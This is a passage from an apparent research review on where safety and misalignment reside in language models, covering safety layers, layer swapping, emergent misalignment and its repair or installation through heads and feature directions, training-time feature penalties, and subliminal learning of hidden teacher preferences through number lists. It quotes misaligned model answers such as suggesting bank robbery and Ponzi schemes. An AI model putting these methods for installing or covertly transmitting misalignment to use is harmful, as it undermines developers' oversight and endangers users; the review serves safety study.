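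The second step was to multiply the weights in a range of layers by a constant and count how many of 731 harmless questions the model refused. These questions contained words that can look dangerous, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process. The study adjusted the range to maximise the effect on refusals and called the resulting layers the safety layers. They were layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 6 to 11 in Gemma-2b-it and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini. Freezing them during later fine-tuning preserved much of the models' safety with little loss of performance on the new task. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues also identified safety layers, using pruning, and used them to defend models against jailbreaks.

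Li, Su and colleagues (2026) attempted a replication in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* They found the same gap in the same layers with ten different sets of harmful prompts, but could not reproduce the original refusal counts when they scaled the weights. The code for detecting refusals was not available, so they used GPT-4 as a judge, which agreed closely with a human rater. In Llama 2, the upper boundary of the safety layers could be layer 16, 20, 24 or 29, depending on the questions and which of several peaks one chose. In Llama 3, it could be layer 13, 16 or 28.

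The gap between prompts is therefore robust and shows where a model's states begin to distinguish malicious requests, but it does not identify the weights that turn that distinction into a refusal.

Li and colleagues also tested three methods that select individual weights, neurons or parts of a LoRA adapter. For each method they built ten safety datasets, found a "safety region" with each, and divided the number of components shared by all ten regions by the number in at least one. A score of 1 would mean the regions were identical. Most scores fell between 0.28 and 0.72, and one was 0.01. After the researchers removed components that also mattered for ordinary tasks, most scores fell below 0.4.

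These scores are less damaging than they look, because a component counts only if it appears in all ten regions. If each region contained a random 95% of the same core, the score would be only about 0.60. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost no overlap, but one of the methods scored 0.29 at that size. The methods find something consistent, but its boundaries depend on the data, and much of it is also used for ordinary tasks.

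### Other depths

Studies using other methods disagree about which layers matter most for safety. *Panacea* (2025) describes early to middle layers as the most important in Llama-2-7B. *Tripwire* (2026) finds that the number of neurons per layer selected as relevant to safety peaks in layers 12 to 16 of two Llama models, while most of those selected in Qwen2.5-7B are in layers 15 to 21. That Qwen model has the same number of layers as Zong and colleagues' first pair, yet few of its selected neurons are in layers 8 to 11. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) reports that different layers respond to different kinds of harmful content, so the best layer would depend on the prompts.

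Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, found the largest effects later still. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether a request was safe, or ORPO, which trains a model to prefer good replies over bad ones. They then patched activations between harmful and harmless prompts within each trained model. The effect on refusal peaked in the late layers for every model and training method.

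Patching a late state also carries over what earlier layers have written, so this contradicts the transplants less directly than it seems to. But in Llama, under two of the three kinds of training, the effect was lowest around layer 12, which is harder to reconcile with a special role for layers 8 to 11. If those layers had already written a usable refusal signal, a patch around layer 12 should have carried it. The signal may have been at token positions that the patch did not reach, or these newly trained models may work differently from Zong and colleagues'.

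The components that mattered also varied with the training. In Llama, one attention head in layer 30 had the largest effect after ordinary fine-tuning, and it worked against refusal. After training with written reasoning, the MLP block in layer 31 had the largest effect and promoted refusal. After ORPO, the effects were spread over several MLP blocks. Claiming that refusal generally belongs to MLP blocks therefore needs evidence from more than two pairs of models. The comparison does not fully isolate the training objective, however, because Nguyen and colleagues used 20,000 mostly harmless prompts for the first two kinds of training and a different set of 11,179 for ORPO.

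### Whether the changed weights are specific to safety

Weights that can transfer refusal may also carry much else that the model learned. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested for specificity in directions in weight space rather than in layers. They subtracted each of the base model's weight matrices from the aligned model's, then used singular value decomposition to rank the directions of each difference by strength.

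If $U_k$ contains the $k$ strongest directions as columns, then $P_k=U_kU_k^\top$ keeps the part of any later update $\Delta$ that lies along them. The share of the update that survives is

$$E_k=\frac{\|P_k\Delta\|_F^2}{\|\Delta\|_F^2}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The researchers compared an update that improved the model's mathematics with one that made its replies more harmful. If the strongest directions were specific to safety, the harmful update should have lain along them to an unusual degree. But $E_k$ was about the same for both updates, and about the same as for random directions.

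The strongest directions influenced behaviour more than random ones. Keeping only the part of an update along them improved mathematics more, but also increased harmfulness more. The researchers conclude that these directions are generally effective places to change a model. The difference was sometimes slight. With three quarters of the directions kept, harmfulness in Llama-3.2-1B, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66 for the strongest directions and about 3.55 for random ones. In a small Qwen model, harmfulness was no higher for the strongest directions than for one of the two random controls.

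They then tried the opposite, training on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples and removing the part of the update along the strongest directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical ability, which fell faster than when they removed random directions. In a third test, updates from safety training and harmful training were never the most similar pair, although one might expect them to be if both acted on the same safety mechanism.

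The final test compared activations and found that harmful and helpful prompts occupy overlapping subspaces. This is compatible with the gap reported in the safety-layers study, because overlap between subspaces does not rule out a direction that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. For example, two clouds of points on the left and right of a sheet of paper can each spread in every direction across the sheet, and so span the same subspace, while a vertical line still separates them.

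Ponkshe and colleagues and Zong and colleagues could both be right, because they ask different questions. Transplanting a block of layers could transfer many refusals even if the block's weight changes also serve ordinary tasks. Zong and colleagues checked for mistaken refusals but not for other side effects, such as changes in reasoning or general knowledge, so they did not rule this out. Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear subspaces derived from the largest weight changes, which might miss a small set of neurons specific to safety.

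### Layer swapping across languages

Transplants can also be useful when nobody knows exactly where a behaviour resides. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in languages with little suitable training data. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on English mathematics and another on general instructions in the target language, then replaced the first and last few layers of the mathematics model with those of the language model.

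In Swahili, the merged models solved 32.4% of the problems on average, compared with 29.5% for the mathematics models and 24.7% for the language models. In Japanese, they solved 38.5%, less than the mathematics models' 42.7%. Many choices of layers worked about equally well, so one needs only a rough idea of where each skill is to use the method. Restoring the original weights in the first five and last two layers of the mathematics models did not reduce their gains, which suggests those layers were not necessary.

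Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, adapted the method to safety in Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. They combined a model trained on 2,000 English safety examples with models trained on each language. For every layer, they measured the size of each model's weight change relative to the original weights:

$$n=\frac{\|\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{base}}\|}{\|\theta_{\text{base}}\|}$$

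They scored each layer by its share of the total change in its model, then compared the safety model's score with the language model's at each layer. If one model's score was clearly higher, they used that model's layer. Otherwise they averaged the two layers. A second version made this choice separately for attention and MLP weights.

The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies, averaged over the four languages. "Fixed swap" takes a set range of middle layers from the safety model.

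| Model and judge | Original | Language model | Safety model | Fixed swap | Layers chosen by weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 3 | 46.0 | 53.9 | 24.2 | 31.5 | 31.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3Guard | 32.6 | 37.8 | 16.0 | 21.2 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemma 3 | 41.4 | 51.9 | 41.3 | 40.0 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3Guard | 22.2 | 32.3 | 21.6 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

Swapping clearly made the language models safer, while their performance on general tests stayed about the same. Choosing layers by how much they had changed added little to the fixed swap. Shin and Hwang count 14 wins out of 20 for their method, but four of those 20 comparisons are averages of the others. The judges agreed with human raters on only 77% and 85.5% of a sample of replies.

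A smaller experiment in Bengali gives more evidence about location. The researchers varied how many of the lowest and highest layers of the merged Llama came from the language model, with the safety model supplying the rest. When the number of lowest layers rose from 6 to 10, the average share of unsafe replies, as judged by Qwen3Guard, rose from 19.3% to 28.3%. When the number of highest layers rose from 2 to 6, it rose only from 23.7% to 24.1%. Layers 6 to 9 of the safety model thus contributed much more to safety than layers 26 to 29. This fits the range Zong and colleagues favour better than it fits a late one. The result comes from one language and one judge. It also compares only two groups of four layers, so the layers between them could matter just as much.

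## Emergent misalignment repaired and installed through a few components

Fine-tuning on one kind of harmful data can make a model misbehave in areas the data doesn't cover, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also found the effect after training on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

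If training on a few thousand answers about cars can change how a model responds to almost anything, it may do so through a small part of the model that many behaviours share. To test a candidate part, researchers can restore it to its original state in the misaligned model and see whether that repairs the model. They can also change the same part in the clean model and see whether that installs the misalignment, which often gives a different result from the repair test.

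### Small test models and a shared direction

Most of these experiments use small open models. According to Wang and colleagues, Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, and with a rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix. Their 14-billion-weight models could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of answers stayed coherent. A damaged model also gives strange answers, so most studies count an answer as misaligned only if a judge also finds it coherent.

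A rank-one adapter on an output matrix adds only one direction to the residual stream, so one direction may be enough to explain the misbehaviour. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) averaged a misaligned model's activations over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to the clean model's activations made it misaligned. Ablating the direction, which means subtracting the part of the stream that lies along it, made several misaligned models more aligned. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) point out in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that all of these models came from the same Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct model. The result therefore does not show that unrelated models share the direction.

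### Three heads shared by three fine-tunes

Two models can share a direction even if different components write it to the residual stream. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026), Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared attention heads. They used LoRA to fine-tune three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

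To rank the heads, they first calculated a misalignment direction $v$ for each tuned model, as the average difference between its activations on 50 misaligned answers and on 50 aligned answers to the same prompts. They then patched one head at a time from the tuned model into the base model, at every token of the prompt, and measured

$$R(H)=\cos(h_{\text{patched}},v)-\cos(h_{\text{base}},v)$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at layer 23 and the last prompt token. A head scores highly if its tuned output turns the base model's state towards $v$ before the model has written anything. They chose layer 23 because the tuned models' states had moved a long way towards $v$ there, on every one of ten validation prompts. This left 368 heads in earlier layers to rank.

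Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were among the top five in all three models. Three random lists of five heads would share even one head less than once in a thousand tries. However, the rankings are not independent. Haseeb and Tahir used the same 100 answers, all written by the medical model, for all three directions, so each direction may partly reflect the content and style of those answers. The tuned models also started from the same weights, in which some heads may be better placed than others to influence layer 23. Ranking the heads of a harmless fine-tune would show how much overlap arises without misalignment. The researchers trained a model on good medical advice, but they report only that its preferences barely changed when they restored the five heads ranked highest in the medical model to their base outputs.

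For the main test, each tuned model wrote 16 answers to each of nine prompts while the researchers replaced the outputs of its top five heads with the base model's outputs on the same text. They repeated this with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Measure | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, unmodified model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| With the top five heads restored | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
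| With random heads restored (average) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |
| Advantage over random heads, in points (95% interval) | 10.6 (1.7 to 20.2) | 42.8 (31.9 to 53.9) | 31.5 (19.7 to 44.7) |

In every model, restoring the selected heads removed more misaligned answers than restoring any of the ten random sets, so these heads are better control sites than their neighbours. The answers did not become less coherent. Restoring the selected heads removed about three quarters of the misaligned answers in the finance and sports models, but only about two fifths in the medical one.

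The main limitation is that each rate comes from only nine prompts. The intervals account for this by resampling whole prompts, but nine prompts cannot represent everything a user might ask. These nine also provoked misalignment unusually often. On a broader set of 168 prompts, the unmodified models gave misaligned answers between 26.8% and 34.5% of the time.

Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their patch doesn't show which weight changes caused the misalignment, because it also discards changes made upstream of the heads. In the reverse test, they patched all five tuned heads into the base model, which closed the average gap in similarity to $v$ by 22% for the medical model, 48% for finance and 52% for sports. They didn't generate answers with the patched base model, so it is unknown whether the heads could install misalignment as well as repair it.

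A further experiment swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between the tuned models. It first replaced these outputs in one tuned model with the base model's, then with those of another tuned model, which restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect, on average. The heads seem to carry similar signals in all three models, but the experiment measured only the probabilities of prepared answers.

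### Seventeen heads from a clean model

An exploratory experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 similarly repaired a larger model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The experimenter divided the network into 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP blocks, and kept the 200 components that the fine-tuning adapter had changed most. The experimenter patched each of these from the clean model into the tuned one, then built up a set one component at a time, adding a component only if it improved the score on multiple-choice medical questions without lowering the score on school science questions too much. The final set contained 17 heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP slices.

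A language model then judged written answers to 36 new medical questions, without knowing which treatment had produced which answer.

| Treatment | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Tuned model with 17 clean heads | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Tuned model with three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Tuned model with one direction ablated | 10 | 8 | 18 |
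| Tuned model with an instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |

The patched model gave almost as many safe answers as the clean one and no more unsafe ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same method raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the clean model. It did so only after the experimenter had adjusted the search for Llama.

The evidence that these particular heads matter is weaker than it appears in the table, because the random control covered only the multiple-choice questions. On those questions, the 17 heads improved the score by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random components. The selected heads also raised the score on the science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random set, so part of their effect may be unrelated to medical advice. The results also come from a single training run of each model.

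Patching from a clean model is also bound to succeed eventually, because a tuned model given enough clean outputs computes exactly what the clean model does. The result is interesting because 17 heads were enough. But those heads may only carry a safe answer that earlier layers of the clean model worked out, just as honest activations may have carried a finished answer into the lying model.

### Multiple-choice scores and written answers

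In the same experiment, the researcher tried to install the bad behaviour using a single direction, the difference between the two models' average activations on medical prompts. They added this direction to the clean model and ablated it in the tuned one, then had answers to 15 questions judged.

| Treatment | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean model with the direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 |
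| Clean model with a random direction added | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Tuned model | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Tuned model with the direction ablated | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Installing the direction in the clean model removed its preference for safe options on multiple-choice questions but barely made its written answers more dangerous. The model's margin for the safe option over the unsafe one fell from +25.1 logits to −0.2, while a random direction of the same size lowered it only to +19.9. On 15 questions with written answers, the direction produced two unsafe answers and the random direction produced one, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

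One reason for the discrepancy is that a margin near zero means the model no longer favours the safe answer but does not favour the unsafe one either.

The multiple-choice score was also misleading about repairs. The tuned model with 17 clean heads had a margin of +14.2, far below the clean model's +25.6, although its written answers were nearly as safe. The instruction to be safe scored slightly higher than the three safe examples (12.7 against 11.7) but produced only 10 safe answers, compared with 23 for the examples.

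### Why a successful repair may not work in reverse

The forum experiment's successful repair used 17 heads and its failed installation used one direction, so it is weak evidence that bad advice is easy to remove and hard to install. The experimenter never ran the matching test of patching the 17 heads from the tuned model into the clean one. Using the same direction for both removal and installation gives a smaller asymmetry. Ablating it reduced unsafe answers from 12 to 5, while adding it increased them from 0 to 2.

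We should expect some asymmetry between repairing and installing a behaviour, even if a component plays exactly the same role in both models. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer whenever an internal score is above zero, and fine-tuning raises that score from −6 to +2. If one component contributes 3 of those 8 points, removing its contribution lowers the tuned model's score to −1 and makes its answers safe. Adding the same contribution to the clean model raises its score only to −3, so its answers stay safe. If the clean model instead started at −1 and the tuned model at +7, the result would be reversed, because adding 3 points would make the clean model unsafe but removing 3 would leave the tuned model unsafe. Removing a contribution tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour and adding it tests whether it is sufficient, but neither test measures how much of the behaviour resides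 in the component.

The experimenter suggested a different explanation. A LoRA adapter leaves the original weights frozen, so the safe behaviour may still be there and need only a small change to restore it. If so, full fine-tuning, which changes the original weights, should be harder to repair. Drake and Eberstadt provide some evidence against this, because they partly repaired a model whose original weights had changed. They fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, then ablated the misalignment direction they had calculated from that model's own activations. The share of misaligned answers fell from 21.4% to 9.8%, while ablating a random direction had almost no effect.

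### Directions that work both ways

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported both installing and repairing emergent misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. This network breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and each feature has its own direction in the residual stream. The researchers compared feature activity in GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning, selected the 1,000 of 2.1 million features whose activity had risen most, and tested them by adding their directions to the original model's activations.

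The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on speech by morally dubious characters. Adding its direction made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. The other nine features in the final set also had effects in both directions. The researchers limited the strength of each intervention so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

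This result is compatible with the forum experiment's failure. Wang and colleagues searched a thousand candidates for the ones best at installing misalignment, whereas the forum experiment tried one direction without selecting it for that purpose. That direction was the difference between two models' average activations, so it also included every other change that fine-tuning made.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues applied a similar method to four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026). They chose 126 features that looked relevant based on descriptions of what activates them, and 25 of these could install misalignment. One feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with 35% after the most harmful fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never had such an effect in the three models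 where the researchers tested them.

But a feature's ability to install misalignment did not predict its ability to repair it. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, subtracting the feature that was best at installing misalignment did not consistently repair the fine-tuned models. Some of the best repairs came from adding features that fine-tuning had weakened. For example, strengthening a feature for the assistant's description of its own role lowered misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7% in a Llama model trained on bad medical advice. A model can therefore be repaired by strengthening a feature that competes with the misalignment, without changing the components that produce it.

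Drake and Eberstadt found a direction that installs misalignment when added to a model but does not repair it when ablated. They built it in the clean instruct version of Qwen2.5-32B, without any data from misaligned models. Adding it to that model raised the rate of misaligned answers to 11.5%. Ablating it from the model trained on bad medical advice left the rate at 27.3%, compared with 10.1% when they ablated that model's own direction. Ablating the clean model's direction worked best at the last layer, where it acts directly on the output, so the test was not ideal.

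The same study shows that installation also depends on the model that receives the direction. A direction taken from models trained on insecure code produced misaligned answers 2.8% of the time in models that shared only their pretraining with the source models, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. It produced no misaligned answers in 800 from the clean instruct model, though the other direction had produced 11.5% at the same strength.

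Patching activations can also install misalignment, if the patch covers enough of the text. Loos and Eberle transferred several behaviours through keys and values, including bad medical advice. Their tuned Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, and the base model never did. When they patched the tuned model's keys and values into the base model for every token, including those it generated, the base model gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time, a recovery score of 0.67.

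In the Qwen models, patching in the tuned model's keys and values for every prompt token except the last was not enough to install misalignment, though the reverse patch still suppressed it in the tuned model. Installation was much more successful when the patch included the last prompt token. Without that test, the results would have suggested that misalignment can be removed through the prompt but not installed through it.

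### The size of a weight change and its effect

The forum experiment also compared how much the adapter had changed each component with how much patching that component changed the model's behaviour. The rank correlation was −0.167, so patching the more heavily changed components tended, if anything, to affect behaviour slightly less. The experimenter took this as a sign that fine-tuning had rearranged what the model could already do rather than adding a new mechanism.

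A correlation near zero is weak support for that conclusion, because the size of a weight change is a poor measure of its importance. In the first-order approximation that Sun and colleagues used for weight transplants, the effect of changing a component's weights by $\Delta\theta$ on a measure $F$ of the behaviour is

$$\Delta F\approx\|\Delta\theta\|\,\|\nabla_\theta F\|\cos\varphi$$

where $\nabla_\theta F$ is the slope of $F$ with respect to those weights and $\varphi$ is the angle between the change and the slope. Ranking components by the size of their change uses only the first factor, $\|\Delta\theta\|$. A large change at a right angle to the slope has no effect on $F$, to this approximation.

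The heads may also have carried signals from changed weights in earlier layers, as the head in the French-reply example did. The experimenter says the adapter was attached to the output matrices of MLP blocks, yet the search selected only attention heads. If that description is complete, those heads were control sites whose own weights had not changed.

But then it is unclear how they passed the first filter, which kept the 200 most heavily changed components. Either the adapter also changed attention weights, or much of the list consisted of components tied at zero, in which case the correlation would mean little. The experimenter apparently patched only those 200 components individually, and leaving out the least changed components would also tend to weaken any correlation.

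Vetter and colleagues found a similar pattern in activations. The features whose activity changed most during fine-tuning were not the ones with the strongest effects on behaviour. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with misalignment and responded to things like the structure of the prompt.

The direction of a weight change may be more informative than its size. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code with LoRA, the update was 3.7 times as concentrated along their misalignment direction as expected by chance. The ratio was 1.7 for LoRA training on secure code and 1.4 for full fine-tuning on insecure code, which produced hardly any misaligned answers. But the LoRA update was not concentrated along the direction they had built in the clean model, so the effect may depend on deriving the direction from a misaligned model of the same kind.

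### Blocking features during training

If a few features are responsible for emergent misalignment, then holding them in place during fine-tuning should prevent it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested this in *BLOCK-EM* (February 2026) on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Using a sparse autoencoder at layer 20, they selected 20 features that could both install misalignment in the clean model and repair it in a misaligned one.

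They then fine-tuned the clean model on bad financial advice with an added penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_k-z_k^{\text{base}})^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,z_k^{\text{base}}-z_k)^2\Big]$$

Here $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$ in the model being trained, and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activity in a frozen copy of the clean model on the same text. $K^+$ contains the selected features that had become more active in the misaligned model, and $K^-$ those that had become less active. If a feature in $K^+$ has an activity of 2 in the clean model, raising it to 3 adds 1 to the penalty and raising it to 4 adds 4, while lowering it adds nothing. The penalty therefore applies only to the changes associated with misalignment, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

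Without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The rate fell to 21% with $\lambda=1{,}000$, and the answers stayed coherent. It fell to 2.8% with $\lambda=100{,}000$, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing layers 21 to 32 during training worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% with almost no loss of coherence.

The same 20 features also worked for other training data. Across six kinds of harmful data, penalising them with $\lambda=13{,}000$ reduced misalignment by 93% on average. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and success at the narrow task, giving the harmful advice in the training data, fell by about 4%. The models therefore still learned the bad advice but mostly did not misbehave elsewhere, which is unusually good evidence that the penalty acted specifically on broader misalignment.

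The controls suggest that the choice of features matters. Penalising random features, or features chosen only because their activity had changed most, had little effect or only part of the effect. A penalty at layer 32 also had a much weaker effect, but the sparse autoencoder there came from a different version of the model, so the comparison between layers isn't entirely fair.

Constraining a model during training can also make it more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt steered models away from the misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in a 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in a smaller one. Steering along random directions did not cause such a rise. One possible reason is that training adjusts the weights to counteract the constant steering, which leaves the model more misaligned once the steering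 stops. BLOCK-EM's penalty adds nothing to the activations, so the weights have no steering to counteract.

### Where the misalignment returned

With BLOCK-EM, misalignment gradually returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more than one pass through the data, even with strong penalties. After two passes with $\lambda=3{,}000$, about 32% of answers were misaligned. The penalty stayed close to zero throughout, so the penalised features had not become active again and the misalignment had returned through a different mechanism.

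The misalignment also returned when layers 21 to 32, which the penalty did not reach, were frozen, so its return did not require changes in those layers.

The researchers then patched activations from the clean model into the model whose misalignment had returned. Replacing the layer-20 state of every newly generated token eliminated misaligned answers. No answers were incoherent, and 2% were refusals. The later layers kept their altered weights but produced no misaligned answers from the clean states. As with Chaudhury's patches, the patch replaces the combined effect of every layer up to that point, so the result points to layers 1 to 20 together rather than layer 20 alone.

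Another experiment patched only the states of the prompt, one layer at a time, and then let the model write normally. Patches in earlier layers reduced misalignment more than patches at layer 20 or later. Ustaomeroglu and Qu count this as weak evidence that the return began in the earlier layers. Part of the pattern may come from the method, because an early patch has more opportunities to affect the answer, wherever the misalignment arises. When the model generates a token, attention brings in information from the prompt at every layer. A patch after layer 5 can change that information in layers 6 to 32, while a patch after layer 25 can change it only in the last seven.

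The researchers also repeated their feature search in the model whose misalignment had returned and found a new set of 20 at layer 20. The new features averaged 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original ones, on a score that adds the misalignment a feature can install to the misalignment it can remove. When the researchers penalised both sets, misalignment stayed consistently lower during long training. The original features were thus one effective route to misalignment at layer 20, but further training could use others, much as optimised edits could make a model truthful through many different heads.

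## Behaviours planted at a known depth

Researchers looking for the components behind refusal or emergent misalignment have no known right answer to check against. They usually test a proposed location by intervening there, but such interventions can succeed in many places. Boglioni and colleagues argue that comparing one localisation method with another is circular, because it measures only whether the two agree.

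When experimenters plant a behaviour at a known site, they can check whether a localisation method finds it. Examples include the unlearning experiments that wrote facts into known weights and a rank-one misalignment adapter on a single matrix. Other experiments plant a change in one model and test whether it appears at the same depth in a second model that learns from the first.

### Subliminal learning

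In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a student model picks up a teacher model's hidden preference from data that seem unrelated to it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. A standing instruction tells the teacher that it loves owls. The teacher then continues lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144, 711, it might write 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher and is trained without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

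The effect depends heavily on how the student is fine-tuned. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with a rank-1 adapter.

The shared starting point helps to explain why number lists can carry a preference. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the common starting weights by a small change $d$, and the student learns to copy the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs. If $J$ contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights, the two models' outputs differ by about $Jd$. One training step of size $\eta$ on half the squared error then changes the student's weights by

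$$\delta=\eta J^\top Jd, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta^\top d=\eta\|Jd\|^2\ge 0$$

To this approximation, the student's step never points away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive a related result for a small network with two separate outputs. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits with one output, and the student learns to copy only the other, using random noise as input. The student still classifies digits better than chance, and the improvement can pass only through the layers that both outputs share.

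But the student doesn't have to change at the same depth as the teacher. The step in layer $l$ is $\eta J_l^\top(Jd)$, where $J_l$ contains the slopes for that layer's weights. This step depends on the whole difference in outputs, so layer $l$ can change in the student even if it did not change in the teacher. Experiments are needed to find out whether the student changes at the same depth.

### A teacher steered at chosen layers

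In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) replaced the teacher's instruction with a steering vector $v$. They trained $v$ to make the model produce a target, such as an animal's name or the false statement that Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple. While the teacher wrote number lists, they added $v$ to the residual stream in a chosen run of layers, at every token. They used the greatest strength that still let the teacher do the task. They then trained each student on 10,000 lists, using rank-8 adapters on the attention and MLP matrices.

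To look for traces of $v$ in the student, they compared its residual stream at the last token of a prompt $p$ with that of the same model before fine-tuning:

$$\Delta h^{(l)}(p)=h^{(l)}_{\text{tuned}}(p)-h^{(l)}_{\text{base}}(p), \qquad s^{(l)}=\cos\!\big(\mathbb{E}_p[\Delta h^{(l)}(p)],\,v\big)$$

The alignment score $s^{(l)}$ is 1 if the average shift at layer $l$ points exactly along $v$, 0 if it is perpendicular and −1 if it points the opposite way. The shift appeared with all three kinds of prompt: questions about the target, requests for numbers and unrelated everyday questions.

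Morgulis and Hewitt tried five steering windows in each of four models with three to about seven billion weights, averaging over six targets and two training runs. When the teacher's window started later, the student's alignment peaked at a later layer. When they subtracted $v$ from the teacher's stream instead of adding it, the student generally shifted in the opposite direction. They plot these scores but don't count how often the peak fell inside the window, so the plots show a consistent trend without giving a success rate.

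A second experiment measured how much of $v$ could be recovered from the lists alone. The researchers froze the model and trained a single new vector to reproduce the lists. Its average cosine similarity to $v$ over the nine animals was 0.75 in DeepSeek-7B, 0.68 in Phi-3-mini, 0.67 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.52 in Llama-3.2-3B. It was close to zero for lists from an unsteered teacher. The similarity varied more for longer phrases, from 0.155 to 0.968 in Qwen.

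These similarities are good evidence that the lists encode a particular direction, but they are little evidence of its depth, because the default steering window covered nearly the whole network. The method also requires knowing what kind of change to look for. In preliminary tests, it failed when the teacher's preference came from an instruction.

The moving peak is more direct evidence about depth, but it does not show which weights changed. Adapters at layer 5 could write a different signal that later layers turn into something like $v$ by layer 15. Cosine similarity also ignores the size of a shift, so the peak may not be where the student changed most. Switching off the student's adapters one layer at a time would show whether the decisive ones are at the layer where the teacher was steered.

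### Training only the first layer

Another way to study depth is to train only some of the student's layers. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* that, in earlier experiments on text-only models, updating the first layer alone was enough to transmit a preference. They tested whether the same was true of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which works with images as well as text.

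A teacher model was trained to choose the panda whenever it appeared beside another animal. The teacher then counted shapes in unrelated pictures and wrote eight numbers from a range that depended on the count. One student model trained on 8,000 of these answers. A control student trained on answers to the same pictures from a teacher without the preference. Each student then chose among pictures of six animals, including a panda, in 1,200 trials.

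| Layers trained in the students | Control student chose panda | Panda teacher's student chose panda | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All language layers | 31.67% | 41.58% | +9.92 (7.83 to 12.08) |
| Layer 0 only | 34.08% | 31.50% | −2.58 (−4.17 to −1.00) |

Training layer 0 alone failed to transmit the preference, but Hatami and colleagues tried no other single layer, so the failure may not be specific to layer 0. A single-layer adapter may have had too little capacity or needed a different learning rate. Hatami and colleagues used the same rate throughout, whereas Feng and colleagues found that the best rate changes with an adapter's rank.

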